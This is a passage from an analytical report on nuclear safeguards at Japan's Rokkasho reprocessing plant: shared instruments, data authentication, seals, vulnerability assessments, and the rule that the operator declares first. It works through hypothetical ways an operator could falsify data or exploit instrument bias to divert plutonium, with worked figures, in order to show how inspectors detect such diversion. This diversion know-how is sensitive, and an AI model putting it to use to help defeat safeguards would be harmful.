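The inspectors' equipment includes extra sensors that check the air flow on the input and output accountability tanks, as some protection against trouble in the tubes. The IAEA also maintains the electronics. According to Plenteda and colleagues, by 2014 it was upgrading the hardware and software for the 12 vessels and adding a portable system to calibrate the gauges in place.

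Inspectors also need to know what volume each height of liquid represents. Staff calibrate each tank by adding measured amounts of liquid and recording the pressure after each one. The IAEA identified just under 100 vessels that mattered for safeguards. For the most important, its inspectors followed three complete calibration runs. For others, they watched at least one run and recorded their own data. For the least important, they took the operator's data and fitted their own equations to it, so even an accurate gauge on one of those vessels could give a false volume if the operator's data were false.

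On the other 80 vessels, inspectors rely on copies of the operator's signals. Most of the sensors are ordinary industrial pressure gauges, but they also include temperature sensors and some neutron detectors on the extraction equipment. JNFL needs these sensors to run the plant, so it has its own reason to keep them working.

According to Fujimaki's summary, LASCAR advised that where inspectors could not install their own instruments, they should copy the operator's signal close to the detector. This helps explain the design, because a split near the detector leaves less cable and fewer devices in which somebody could change the signal before it reaches the inspectors. Fujimaki's wording also suggests that the forum preferred independent instruments, but at Rokkasho inspectors use copied signals for 80 of the 92 vessels.

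Software evaluates the data from both sets of gauges. Fujimaki's diagram of the plant marks equipment that supplies volume data every three minutes. The program looks for events, such as a tank filling or emptying, and compares them with the expected pattern. It also compares the volume leaving one tank with the volume reaching the next. For example, if 500 litres left a tank and only 480 arrived, the inspectors would want to know why. At Karlsruhe, inspectors made such comparisons by eye from paper charts. Johnson and Ehinger call this kind of monitoring the "center piece" of the safeguards approach at Rokkasho.

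The gauges cannot replace laboratory samples. Acid and uranium, like plutonium, add to the density, so two tanks with the same readings can contain different amounts of plutonium.

### Sampling through the operator's tubes

Both inspectorates take their samples through JNFL's automatic system. Samples travel in what the plant calls jugs, small plastic vials inside protective cartridges. The inspectorates give the operator a sampling schedule. On the operator's command, a machine reserved for inspectors' jugs feeds an empty one, its vial under vacuum, into a network of aluminium pipes. Air drives the jug at 20 metres a second to a sampling bench, where a needle pierces the seal and the vacuum draws in liquid from the selected tank. The full jug then travels through the pipes to the inspectorates' laboratory.

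The 23 benches in six buildings can each serve up to 24 vessels, giving up to 552 sampling points. Because the network is shared, the operator could cheat by sending the jug to the wrong tank, or by stopping it on the way and replacing the contents.

JNFL has light sensors along the pipes to check that jugs take the correct route and to find any that get stuck. The inspectorates installed their own sensors at strategic points rather than rely on JNFL's. The inspectorates' sensors follow each jug from the feeding machine to the bench and on to the laboratory, and time each flight. A jug at full speed covers 200 m in ten seconds, so a stop or detour would make the flight longer. The sensors also distinguish jugs going to the operator's laboratory from those going to the inspectors'. Tracking a jug does not prove that its liquid came from the declared tank. The inspectorates' tracking system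 is also meant to confirm that the sampling points remain connected to the declared benches, and Fujimaki lists the tank gauges as a further check on sampling.

The operator's system also limits when inspectors can take samples, because it can sample only a few vessels at once and its schedule needs a lot of advance planning. Ehinger and Johnson call this "a definite handicap" for random sampling at short notice. With these limits and the liquid constantly moving, inspectors could not take enough samples at the monthly inventory check. They therefore carry out smaller checks about every ten days, when most of the plutonium is in tanks they can measure. Sensors along the pipes could protect the samples, but could not solve the problem of sampling at short notice.

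### Neutron detectors on the glove boxes

The Plutonium Inventory Measurement System is installed on the glove boxes of the conversion line. Its 142 detectors are tubes of helium-3, a gas that reacts with neutrons, and they feed 30 electronic units called hubs. An optical fibre loop connects the hubs to a computer, which timestamps the data and calculates the count rates. A second computer uses these rates and laboratory data on the solution that entered the line to calculate how much plutonium and uranium each box contains.

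Inspectors use the results to check the inventory each month and to follow the powder between checks. When the operator, JNFL, cleans out the line for the yearly inventory, the system shows how much material remains. JNFL uses the system too. Tamura and Sampei write in *An improvement of maintainability and reliability for Safeguards equipment in RRP* that JNFL introduced it for its own accounting as well as for inspections.

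Sharing detectors weakens the inspectors' check on the operator's figures, because a detector error may affect both sets of figures equally and not show up when they are compared. For example, if a glove box holds 10 kg of plutonium and the system reads 5% high, the operator declares 10.5 kg and the inspectors also find 10.5 kg. Inspectors would have to discover the error another way, such as by comparing the solution that entered the line with the canisters that left it.

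The system has given misleading readings without any tampering, as happened with the filtered samples at Karlsruhe. *Investigation into Cause of Increasing Count Rate on PIMS at RRP(I)* (Shimizu, Tamura and colleagues, 2015) reports that neutron counts rose steadily during a long pause in production, although no new powder had entered the boxes. JNFL and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency tested several explanations, including changes in the powder's moisture and oxygen content, and traced the rise to packing material that contained fluorine. Alpha particles from plutonium can release extra neutrons when they strike fluorine, so more contact between the powder and the packing produced more neutrons from the same amount of plutonium.

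JNFL also appears to be responsible for maintaining the system. Tamura and Sampei, who work for the company, report that it imported the equipment in 2000 and could no longer buy spare parts for the hubs. They were concerned that a breakdown could seriously affect both the company's accounts and the inspectors' checks. JNFL planned to design new hubs that could diagnose their own faults, and to finish installing them in 2020 in cooperation with the IAEA and JSGO. The inspectors therefore depended on JNFL to replace a central part of their equipment.

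### Canisters, stores and waste

The operator has less influence over the measurement of the finished product. Before filling a canister, the operator's staff place it in the inspectors' measuring station, which records its empty weight. They then load it with three cans of powder and bring it back. The scale is accurate to better than 0.042%. Two rings of neutron detectors measure the plutonium and correct for moisture in the powder. Plutonium isotopes emit neutrons at different rates, so the calculation starts from the operator's figures for the different isotopes, which three gamma detectors check.

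After measuring the canister, the inspectors track it to try to avoid having to measure it again. Neutron detectors and eight cameras monitor it along the corridors to the store. Inside the store, cameras monitor the storage pits, and neutron detectors monitor the entrance hatch, the unloading position and the personnel door. A metal seal closes the back door. If either the cameras or the detectors fail, the inspectors still have a record from the other. The IAEA and the state share all of this equipment, and the operator does not use it.

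The IAEA does not share the uranium bottle equipment, but using it still involves the other parties. The IAEA's inspector tells the operator, through the Japanese inspector, which bottles to bring, and the operator supplies the rack that holds each bottle during the measurement.

Inspectors check waste because an operator could hide plutonium in it or falsely claim to have thrown plutonium away. The plant melts its most radioactive waste into glass, and inspectors use detectors there to compare slow neutrons with fast ones. Because water slows neutrons, the comparison shows whether a canister contains glass or still holds liquid.

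All three parties use the two systems that measure waste crates. For one system, the operator provides the ratio of curium to plutonium, based on the building the waste came from. With the other, the operator measures a batch of crates and gives the inspectors a list of results, and the inspectors remeasure some of the crates at random. Remeasuring would expose a false entry in the list but not a counter that always reads low, because both measurements would be too low.

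The parties also planned to share JNFL's counter for waste drums but, according to Ehinger and Johnson, could not justify the cost of authenticating it. Inspectors instead bring a gamma detector on a trolley. The detector takes about 15 minutes per measurement, should detect less than 1 g of plutonium and does not depend on the operator's isotope figures. Fujimaki's 2006 paper still lists the drum counter as part of the inspection system, so the parties may have dropped the plan later.

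### The inspectors' computer

Cables carry signals from the instruments to cabinets in the plant's buildings. A network then carries them to a server, which stores the data and sends them to evaluation computers for the inspectors. *Installation of inspection data collection system at RRP* (2004), a paper from the NMCC, dates the cabinets and the server to 2003 and the cables to 2004. During test operation, the system collected about 10,000 files a day.

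The IAEA developed software, the Integrated Inspector Information System, to bring this material together. From that experience, Johnson and Ehinger concluded that such a system should combine the instrument readings with operator declarations and laboratory results, flag discrepancies, and warn inspectors when an instrument is not working properly. They also concluded that it should have no physical connection to any system that runs the plant.

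The stated reason for this separation is safety, since a fault in the inspectors' network must not disturb a plant that is handling radioactive acid. The separation should also protect the inspectors' database, because nobody could get into it through the control system. Splitting signals at the sensor keeps the two systems separate because the inspectors' copy does not pass through the operator's control computer.

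But the inspectors' computer can't be completely isolated, because it needs the operator's declarations. Johnson and Ehinger write that the data systems of the operator, the state and the IAEA have to be "integrated, but independent". At Rokkasho the parties designed these systems when the plant was almost finished, and the IAEA started on its software much too late. These delays led to expensive changes to the declaration format and to how data was sent.

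Although data collection was automatic, inspectors spent a great deal of time reviewing the camera pictures, even with software to help. Ehinger and Johnson think other automatic sensors could have replaced some of the cameras. They consider well-trained inspectors inside the plant more valuable than any of the equipment.

According to ATOMICA, almost all the safeguards data goes into a single inspection database. The state and the IAEA each take the data they need and evaluate it separately. If somebody changed a reading before it reached the database, both would start from the same false figure.

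## How shared instruments were sealed and their data authenticated

When two inspectorates use the same reading, it must be protected before it reaches either of them. Ehinger and Johnson write that most of the systems installed at Rokkasho had little or no authentication in their original design. The parties had to modify the systems later, which made them significantly more expensive.

Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008) point out in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* that "authentication" has several meanings in this field. Data authentication is cryptographic proof that data came from a known sensor at the stated time and that nobody has altered it since. Equipment authentication is assurance that the instrument is the approved one and that nobody has tampered with it. Shared instruments need both, because an altered gauge can still send correctly signed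 data.

Specialists knew about the problem of authenticating operators' instruments before the equipment arrived. Sonnier, Mangan and colleagues (1989), in *Authentication of Operator-Designed Monitoring Systems*, wrote that the IAEA had already received offers to use operator-designed systems and expected more. Their concerns included protecting the systems' components and the information passing between them. In 1992 the LASCAR forum made proper authentication a condition for using an operator's instruments.

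The detailed IAEA policy on joint use that Tolk and colleagues cite took effect on 26 April 2006, the month after JNFL began test runs with spent fuel at Rokkasho. Much of the equipment was already in place, so its designers could not have worked to that text. An earlier policy may have existed, and the IAEA already had a general procedure for authorising instruments.

Johnson and Ehinger wrote in their 2010 paper that early consultation and valid security tests could have avoided much of the work on later changes. This seems safer than their view elsewhere that these steps would have made the changes unnecessary, because at first the IAEA could not say what it needed and JNFL's contracts made changes difficult.

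### Whom the IAEA guards against

The IAEA requires a security review before it authorises any equipment for safeguards. According to Tolk and colleagues, reviewers assume that the adversary is the plant's operator, supported by the host state. Tolk and Zendel call this the "National Level Threat". Such an adversary has experts, factories, computing power and plenty of time. It can reach everything outside the sealed enclosures, including the communication cables, and it knows everything about the instrument except the passwords and secret cryptographic keys.

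This is a design assumption, not an accusation against Japan or JNFL. The part about knowledge was realistic at Rokkasho, because JNFL had helped develop some of the inspectors' review software, had sent an expert to the IAEA's project team and owned several of the sensors. The IAEA could not protect the instruments by keeping their design secret, so it had to rely on secret keys and on enclosures that would show signs of entry.

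Tolk and Zendel describe partners who find the restrictions frustrating and ask why the IAEA does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that such trust would often allow a partner to change the equipment or its data, and the IAEA could then no longer call its conclusion independent. They add that "I don't know" is the only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment if that equipment lacks adequate protection.

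Protection can also help an honest operator. Tolk and colleagues note that if nobody can tell a faulty reading from a forged one, an innocent error can bring a legitimate plant under suspicion.

Ehinger and Johnson wrote that the measures at Rokkasho had to assure inspectors that data came from a known source and that nobody had altered, removed or substituted it. For unattended systems, they thought this assurance should match what banks and intelligence services expect. They also wanted to prevent the operator from using shared data to adjust its declarations, and the state from using its knowledge of the systems to help the operator defeat an investigation. Cryptography is much better at detecting false data than at stopping someone from misusing genuine data, so the IAEA also had to control who could see the readings and when.

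### From the gauge to a sealed cabinet

The input accountability tank is one of the 12 vessels that have the IAEA's own pressure gauges. The gauge converts the air pressure in the tank's dip tube into an electrical signal. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, reads the gauge and passes the result to a PC. The PC stores the data temporarily, checks the equipment's condition and sends authenticated data to the inspectors' central computer.

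Until data is cryptographically signed, only physical protection can show whether someone has changed it. Tolk and colleagues therefore require tamper-indicating enclosures or conduit around the sensors, the cables that carry raw data, the cabinets where it is processed and the stored keys. In Ehinger and Johnson's description, authentication appears to begin at the PC. If so, the gauge, the controller and the cables between them needed physical protection.

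Opening a tamper-indicating enclosure must leave evidence, but the enclosure does not have to be strong enough to keep everyone out. Seals hold its movable parts together. The IAEA glossary describes passive seals, which have individual markings and can be used only once, and active seals, which contain a battery and electronics. An active seal may send light through a loop of optical fibre and record each time someone opens or closes the loop. Inspectors must examine the enclosure and the way the seal is attached as well as the seal itself, because someone could get in through a hole in the enclosure and leave the seal intact.

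For joint-use equipment, Tolk and Zendel allow either IAEA seals or common seals, which the parties share. Ehinger and Johnson also list cameras and sensors for motion, heat and radiation as ways to protect installed systems. Tolk and colleagues want equipment sealed during shipment, storage and use, whenever an unauthorised person might reach it. They consider an ordinary locked cabinet inadequate unless the IAEA has certified it or added equivalent protection.

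Long cables make this much harder. Tolk and colleagues describe an unnamed plant where builders had laid long cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitised their signals, without putting the cables in tamper-indicating conduit. When the parties discovered the mistake, they had to fit several hundred metres of conduit. They could only pull cable through short lengths of it, so they also needed sealed junction boxes. Inspectors then had to check all the extra surfaces and seals, which can require an escort and even scaffolding.

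Placing the electronics next to the sensors would have avoided much of this work. Signed data can travel through an ordinary cable because inspectors will detect any change when they check the signature. Tolk and colleagues also recommend enclosures that monitor themselves for intrusion. With enough of this active protection, inspectors might need to examine the surfaces only when something unusual has happened.

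Sealing also affects repairs. Under the rules that Tolk and colleagues describe, only IAEA staff may maintain the parts on which security depends, and the IAEA must approve any upgrade. The neutron detectors on Rokkasho's glove boxes do not fit these rules easily, since JNFL was to replace their electronic hubs, though in cooperation with the IAEA. The new hubs may have needed another security review. According to the glossary, if someone compromises a part on which security depends, the IAEA cannot authenticate the equipment's data or use the equipment for independent measurements.

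### Signing and encrypting the data

A digital signature is a number calculated from the data and a secret. In a typical scheme, the sealed equipment holds a private key, and the inspectors have a matching public key. The calculation can be written as

signature = S(private key, sensor identity + time + reading)

result of check = V(public key, sensor identity + time + reading, signature)

where S produces the signature and V checks it. Suppose the equipment signs a reading of 24,000 pascals taken at 10:03. If somebody changes the reading to 23,000 or the time to 10:04, the check fails. Making a new signature that passes would require the private key, and nobody can work that out from the public key in any practical amount of time.

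Tolk and colleagues also accept message authentication codes, which do a similar job with one secret key shared by sender and receiver. They are simpler, but anyone who can check a code can also produce one. If the Japanese inspectors held the key to check readings from a shared instrument, the IAEA could not use the code to rule out a reading fabricated by the state. With a digital signature, both inspectorates can have the public key, and neither can use it to forge data.

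Both methods can reveal a changed reading but not a missing one, which has no signature to check. Inspectors can detect a gap if they know how many readings to expect. Some of the equipment at Rokkasho supplies volume data every three minutes, or 480 readings a day, so if only 479 arrive, inspectors know that one is missing. The PCs attached to the IAEA's gauges buffer the data, so a short network fault need not cause a permanent gap.

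Signing data does not hide it, so anyone with access to the cable can read a signed but unencrypted pressure reading. Tolk and Zendel therefore treat all unencrypted data that leaves a tamper-indicating enclosure as already shared. This includes data on the equipment's own condition, from which another party could learn when an instrument had failed. Where one device triggers another, as the radiation detectors in the fuel canals trigger cameras, they want the trigger signal disguised so that it does not reveal how sensitive the detector is.

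Ehinger and Johnson list four kinds of software protection besides general encryption:

- IPsec, a widely used set of rules for authenticating and encrypting traffic between computers on a network.
- "Sign and forward", which they do not define. The name suggests that equipment signs the data first and then passes it on to its users, who can all check that they received the same thing.
- Different levels of password control, which limit what each user can see or change.
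- Delayed access, which keeps data from the operator or the state for a set time, mainly so that the operator commits itself to a declaration first.

The list appears in a discussion of Rokkasho but does not match each method with an instrument. Johnson and Ehinger present almost the same list as methods that "can be used" in general. Ehinger and Johnson report that the gauges on the 12 most important vessels had authenticated transmission. For most of the other systems, the public record does not show who held the keys, where the data were signed or which data the other parties received late.

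IPsec protects data only while it travels between two computers, but a signature can stay attached to a reading for years. If Rokkasho's shared inspection database keeps the original signatures, either inspectorate can check a reading again after retrieving it, without having to trust whoever controls the database.

Signing data makes it less important who owns the computer that stores it. Tolk and colleagues report that in at least one installation, which they do not identify, authenticated data crossed the host country's network and was stored on its computers. The host could have deleted files or cut the connection, but it could not have changed a reading unnoticed. If the host was not meant to read the data, the equipment also had to encrypt it.

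### Vulnerability assessments

A vulnerability assessment is a formal search for weaknesses that an instrument's developers missed, which can remain even in a design with seals and signatures. Tolk and colleagues say that the IAEA requires either a review by its own experts or an assessment by an outside party before it authorises an instrument. The reviewers examine the design or the equipment itself to determine whether the assumed adversary could make the instrument produce false data without the inspectors noticing.

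Tolk and Zendel explain that joint use requires the IAEA to examine the system as the parties will use it, in addition to the normal review of the instrument. A detector may be secure when only IAEA staff handle it, but sharing can give another party a data connection, a role in maintenance or advance knowledge of its performance. The glossary likewise ties the authorisation of joint-use equipment to the specific case of sharing.

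Ehinger and Johnson go further and recommend third-party tests for every system, including those that only the IAEA uses. They attribute some of Rokkasho's later modifications to the lack of early, valid tests. The results of such tests are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how secure the modified instruments became. Ehinger and Johnson's assessment of the original equipment is credible because they took part in safeguards work and had no evident reason to exaggerate its defects.

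An assessment also goes out of date as software changes and other people learn of flaws that may have been unknown at the time of the review. Tolk and colleagues call for a security plan for each system, including a procedure for restoring confidence in it after a suspected breach. A major upgrade may need a new assessment, so even routine replacement of old electronics can involve the IAEA's security staff as well as its technicians.

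### What a signature leaves unproved

A signature shows that a sensor produced a certain reading, but not that the reading describes the plant correctly. At the input accountability tank, air bubbles trapped around the dip tubes made the gauges show the wrong pressure, and signing those readings would not have corrected them. Readings from the neutron detectors on the glove boxes also rose without any new plutonium, although the neutrons they counted were real. These were accidents, but the assumed adversary could deliberately falsify the conditions around a sensor without touching the electronics or knowing a key.

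A signal split from an operator's gauge is weaker evidence than a reading from an independent gauge. If equipment in the inspectorates' cabinet signs the signals copied from JNFL's gauges on 80 vessels, the signature can prove what arrived at the cabinet, but not that the gauges were accurate or that nobody changed the signals before the split. Mitsutoshi Suzuki of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency and Tom Burr of Los Alamos National Laboratory write in *Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities* (2009) that the security of these signals was not strictly guaranteed.

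If JNFL's gauge reads 3% low, the inspectors' copy of its data is also 3% low. If the IAEA had its own gauge on the same dip tube, the two readings would differ by 3%, and the inspectors would know that at least one was wrong.

Tolk and Zendel allow the IAEA to use data from operator equipment that it does not trust as an additional check on whether other evidence is consistent. The IAEA may sometimes give such data more weight if further measures establish that it is authentic. Much of the value of the 80 copied signals at Rokkasho therefore depends on non-cryptographic checks.

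### Checking the instruments by other means

The most direct check is to take another measurement. According to Suzuki and Burr, the IAEA selects some of JNFL's gauges at random, and an inspector brings an instrument under the IAEA's control to see whether they are working properly. Random selection lets a few checks cover many gauges. If inspectors tested 8 of the 80 at each visit, the chance of testing a particular gauge at least once in 12 visits would be

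1 − (1 − 8/80)¹² = 72%.

These numbers are only an illustration. A successful test shows only that the gauge was working properly at the time, so inspectors need to repeat it with little notice.

Inspectors can test the connections too. Ehinger and Johnson mention portable cable testers and a device for optical fibres, the optical time domain reflectometer. It sends a pulse of light along the fibre and times the reflections. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so

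distance = 200,000 km/s × echo time ÷ 2.

An echo that returns after one microsecond comes from a point 100 m away. Inspectors can compare the pattern of echoes with an earlier one from the same fibre. A new reflection may indicate a damaged connector or tampering, and inspectors would have to examine the line to find out which.

Radiation detectors need a different test. Inspectors can keep a radioactive source of known strength in a sealed container and place it at the detector from time to time. The count should match the expected value, after they allow for radioactive decay:

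expected count = original count × 2^(−t ÷ T)

Here t is the time since the original measurement and T is the source's half-life. Californium-252, often used to test neutron detectors, has a half-life of about 2.6 years, so a source that gave 10,000 counts should give about 7,700 a year later. A different result would suggest a fault in the detector or a change in its surroundings. The seal matters because the test requires the same source each time. Ehinger and Johnson also mention sealed standard containers, which can test the measurement of a whole item in the same way.

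Random samples are a check on the wider system, although the plant's sampling system makes surprise difficult. During short-notice visits, inspectors can make their own observations or measurements, and may notice, for example, that a tank is in use when the data shows it idle. These visits are most useful when the inspectors know the plant well.

### Comparing neighbouring tanks

Inspectors cannot continuously check 80 gauges in person, so they also compare the data from connected tanks, a method its supporters call self-authentication. Inspectors did the same with Karlsruhe's paper charts, but computer records are easier to falsify consistently. The IAEA's gauges on 12 vessels at Rokkasho partly solve this problem, because false data from the other tanks would also have to agree with readings that the operator does not control.

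Suzuki and Burr tested it with a computer model of four tanks in a row. The first and last had authenticated gauges, and the two between them did not. The model predicted the volume, density and concentrations of acid, plutonium and uranium in each tank, 20 values in all. Suzuki and Burr added random measurement errors in 1,000 simulations and then simulated a loss from the second tank. For each value they calculated

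z = (measured value − expected value) ÷ standard deviation,

which shows how unusual a difference is compared with normal measurement error. With a steady flow, the abnormal values appeared in the second and third tanks, but the fourth looked normal. The evidence was therefore in the tanks whose data the operator might falsify, and the authenticated gauge downstream did not confirm it. Suzuki and Burr concluded that this method was not necessarily adequate, and that a longer series of unauthenticated tanks would make detection harder.

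Rokkasho has nearly seven vessels with copied signals for every vessel with an IAEA gauge. The vessels are not arranged in a single line, so this ratio is not the number of copied-signal vessels between one trusted gauge and the next. But the model had two trusted gauges and two untrusted ones, so it was probably more favourable to the inspectors than much of the plant.

Comparing the volumes sent and received worked better when liquid moved in batches. In the simulations, a large, sudden loss showed up clearly at the authenticated tank, even with random measurement errors. To hide it, the operator would have to keep the records of successive tanks consistent in both volume and timing.

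Small differences over a long period are much harder to interpret. Inspectors can add them up:

cumulative difference = sum of (volume sent − volume received) over all batches

Suppose each comparison has a random error of 2 litres and a constant error of 2 litres because one gauge reads slightly low. After 30 batches, the random errors will typically total about 2 × √30, or 11 litres, because many cancel out, while the constant errors will add up to 60 litres. Inspectors cannot tell from the total alone whether a 60-litre difference comes from a poorly calibrated gauge or a more serious cause.

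Suzuki and Burr found the same difficulty in a simulated year of 30 batches. Without constant errors, the cumulative differences indicated which tank had false data. When they gave each tank its own constant error, the trends became unpredictable. They concluded that a small falsification over a long period would be hard to detect whatever the size of the constant error. Inspectors can try to estimate such errors and subtract them, as Suzuki and Burr had proposed in earlier work. Inspectors can also test individual gauges with portable instruments.

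Suzuki and Burr also asked whether fear of discovery might deter an operator from falsifying data. They modelled a game between an operator and an inspector in which one side's gain was the other's loss. The inspector lost more by missing a falsification than by raising a false alarm. In one calculation, the operator almost always acted legally. In another, it falsified data more often at a tank without authentication than at one with it, and higher stakes did not reduce falsification at the unauthenticated tank. Suzuki and Burr invented the payoffs, so the model cannot predict what a real operator would do. They wanted more research before anyone relied on deterrence.

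### Later methods of copying an operator's data

Sandia later developed a more secure way to copy an operator's signal. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, describes a device that branches data from an existing instrument and gives a safeguards inspectorate a cryptographically secure copy. Sandia tested it in 2015 at Westinghouse's nuclear fuel factory at Springfields in Britain, with Euratom, the European inspectorate, rather than the IAEA.

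The device sits in the path of the operator's signal, as close to the sensor as possible. According to *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019), it copies the signal byte by byte without interfering with the plant's operations. It authenticates and encrypts the copy before sending it to the inspectors. Because this happens near the sensor, there is less cable to seal than at Rokkasho, where copied signals first travel to a cabinet in each building.

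The copy is still only as accurate as the operator's instrument. Thomas and colleagues present the device as a complement to inspectors' own instruments. Its data could help explain an anomaly or serve as a backup when other equipment fails.

Finch and colleagues suggest starting with data that operators are unlikely to consider sensitive. They give the example of a plant that seals spent fuel into canisters for permanent disposal. Cranes and transport vehicles there already record weights and movements, and an inspector could compare these records to follow a canister through the plant. Rokkasho's process data is a harder case because it could reveal commercial information.

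The IAEA has also adopted RAINSTORM, a common method for collecting data from its instruments. Finch and colleagues explain that it uses ordinary web communication with public-key cryptography, which includes digital signatures. By 2019, compatible equipment included the IAEA's newer surveillance cameras, a remotely monitored array of seals and an instrument that measures uranium enrichment. A common method should make it easier to protect new instruments from the start. The IAEA's 2022 glossary requires tamper indication, data authentication and encryption for unattended measurements.

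The IAEA is now applying these requirements at the mixed oxide fuel factory that JNFL is building next to the reprocessing plant. *J-MOX Project*, a paper from about 2024 by Chew, Emmer and colleagues on the staff of the IAEA, JSGO and JNFL, says that the IAEA must take part in every step of work on shared equipment, from requirements and design to use and maintenance. A joint technical committee reviews designs, test plans and results before the next stage can begin. The parties are therefore dealing with authentication during design, which they largely failed to do at the reprocessing plant.

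At the new factory, the inspectorates want to use signals from the operator's system for measuring plutonium left in the glove boxes. According to Chew and colleagues, the IAEA still had to determine how to split the signals securely and authenticate the data so that it could reach its own conclusions. It had asked for American support to work on this with Los Alamos, which was developing the system under a contract with JNFL. Los Alamos knows the equipment best, but someone else would need to do the vulnerability assessment to meet Ehinger and Johnson's demand for a third-party test. There appears to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of whether the parties have found a solution.

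## From 2006: who saw the data, when, and how the IAEA reached its own conclusions

JNFL began its test runs with spent fuel in March 2006. The plant had separated no plutonium before then, so a false reading could not have hidden any. The inspectorates then had real declarations to check, and the order in which JNFL, Japan's inspectors and the IAEA saw the readings began to matter.

The test runs were also the first chance to calibrate some of the shared instruments with plutonium. According to Ehinger and Johnson, known amounts went into the glove boxes of the conversion line, and the results were used to adjust the neutron detectors there. The same runs supplied the curium-to-plutonium ratios that one of the waste counters relies on. JNFL uses both systems, so it could learn how far their readings differed from the true contents. An operator needs to know this to keep good accounts, but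 a dishonest one could also use it to decide how much plutonium to take.

### Why the operator has to declare first

The IAEA's general policy is to avoid sharing data, but Tolk and Zendel note that almost every joint-use arrangement involves some. The main safeguard is a rule about timing. In Ehinger and Johnson's version, neither the operator nor the state should normally receive the IAEA's verification data until the operator has made its declaration. Tolk and Zendel explain that because every measurement has some error, an operator who saw the inspectors' reading first could alter its declaration to exploit that error.

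A hypothetical example shows how much plutonium could be at stake. Suppose the inspectors measured all the plutonium entering the process with a single counter that read 0.5% low. If 8,000 kg went in over a year, the counter would show 7,960 kg. The operator has accurate measurements of its own, so it would discover the error if it saw the counter's readings. It could then remove 40 kg, or five significant quantities, and declare an input of 7,960 kg. The declaration would match the counter, and the remaining 7,960 kg would come out at the other end of the plant, so the material balance would also close, with a MUF of zero.

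An operator who has to declare first doesn't know which way the counter errs. If it removes 40 kg anyway and declares 7,960 kg, the outcome depends on luck:

| Error of the inspectors' counter | Inspectors' figure | Declared figure minus inspectors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% low | 7,960 kg | 0 kg |
| None | 8,000 kg | −40 kg |
| 0.5% high | 8,040 kg | −80 kg |

Inspectors might attribute a 40 kg gap to measurement error but would be less likely to do so with an 80 kg gap. The operator would have to take the risk without knowing how likely inspectors were to accept that explanation.

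The power companies' records would probably not expose the theft either. The companies calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contains, and inspectors compare this with the amount the reprocessing plant measures on arrival. Ehinger and Johnson attribute part of the usual difference to poor reactor calculations, and report that studies of past data from Tokai found a separate bias for each type of reactor. A shortfall of 0.5% would be hard to distinguish from such biases.

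Declaring first gives less protection against a constant error once the plant has run for a while. If the IAEA releases its readings after each declaration, the operator can average the past differences. With a random error of 1% on each batch, the average over 100 batches is uncertain by only

1% ÷ √100 = 0.1%,

which is small enough to reveal a constant error of 0.5%. The operator could then allow for it in the next declaration without seeing the next reading. The inspectors can do the same sum, and a persistent difference gives them a reason to recalibrate the counter, although it does not tell them whose instrument is wrong. Tolk and Zendel also allow for data that the IAEA might never share, which is a stronger protection than delay.

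### Why random errors are harder to exploit

Random errors offer much less to a thief, even one who sees every reading before declaring. The amount missing from the declarations can be written as

plutonium hidden = (true total − inspectors' total) + (inspectors' total − declared total)

Inspectors can compare their own total with the declared one, but they cannot see the counter's overall error, which is the difference between their total and the true one. Suppose the year's plutonium arrives in 100 batches of 80 kg. If the counter always reads 0.5% low, that error alone could hide the theft of 40 kg. If the error instead varies randomly from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, it is about 0.4 kg per batch. High and low readings mostly cancel, so the error on the year's total is typically 0.4 × √100, or 4 kg. To steal much more than that, the operator would have to leave a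 visible gap between its declarations and the inspectors' figures.

It might try to do this by choosing its moments. When a reading came out low, it would declare the low figure and keep the difference. When a reading came out high, it would declare the truth. Over the year it would gain on average

8,000 kg × 0.5% × 0.4 = 16 kg,

where 0.4 is the average shortfall in standard deviations, counting high readings as zero. But the differences would become lopsided. If the operator's own measurements are exact, an honest declaration will be above the inspectors' figure about half the time. This operator's declarations would never be above it. The chance of that happening innocently in 20 successive batches is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A more cautious thief would leave a fainter pattern but take less plutonium.

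Inspectors look for patterns over time. A sample chart in the Nuclear Material Control Center's 2026 brochure plots the MUF for successive balance periods, with uncertainty bars, and marks a value that differs significantly from zero.

### What declaring first requires of JNFL

Inspectors cannot compare anything until the operator declares its inventory. Rokkasho's inventory checks come about every ten days, so a declaration that took three days would use up almost a third of the interval. Ehinger and Johnson therefore want the operator to be able to declare its inventory almost immediately at any time, even if it has to use figures from the process control system. They also say the operator's safeguards staff need operating and accounting data in real time. Tokai had only partly converted to digital systems, and its accounting office received no direct data feed, which delayed its reports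 to inspectors.

Speed also matters because plutonium keeps moving through the plant. A declaration therefore has to refer to a fixed moment, which inspectors call the cutoff time. They then have limited time to check the figures before the liquid moves on.

Some procedures have the right order built in. For example, waste crates are remeasured only after JNFL has handed over its results. In the temporary store for mixed oxide powder, inspectors start their calculation from JNFL's figures for the plutonium isotopes and later check these against samples of the solution that fed the line. Elsewhere in Japan, operators of uranium fuel factories and plutonium plants regularly file "mailbox" declarations before they know whether inspectors will come. The Nuclear Regulation Authority passes this data to the IAEA for short-notice inspections.

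The rule cannot work the same way for instruments that JNFL uses itself. The company sees the readings from its own gauges on 80 vessels, and from the glove box detectors, no later than the inspectors do. For these instruments the IAEA can withhold only its own analysis, such as which readings it compared and which it found suspicious.

### What the state could do with its knowledge

The rule covers the state as well as the operator because an official who saw a reading early could pass it on. But Japan's inspectors use 17 of the 19 systems on Ehinger and Johnson's list. Even if they receive every reading late, they gradually learn how the instruments perform, and a state that wanted to help the operator cheat could use that knowledge to defeat the safeguards. Tolk and Zendel count this among the main arguments against joint use.

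The assumed adversary can probably obtain a copy of an instrument and practise on it. It can also build complex radiation sources, and place a source or shielding near a detector to change the result. At Rokkasho, somebody might remove plutonium from a canister and add a neutron source to make up the count. The inspectors' station also weighs the canister and checks the plutonium isotopes with gamma detectors, so a substitute would have to pass all three tests. The state could design one much more easily if it knew how large a discrepancy each test allows.

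The IAEA has several ways to limit this danger besides the seals and the rule that nobody opens shared equipment without its inspectors. It can permanently withhold some data from Japan. Details that would reveal an instrument's weak points are the obvious candidates, but the public record does not show which data it withholds.

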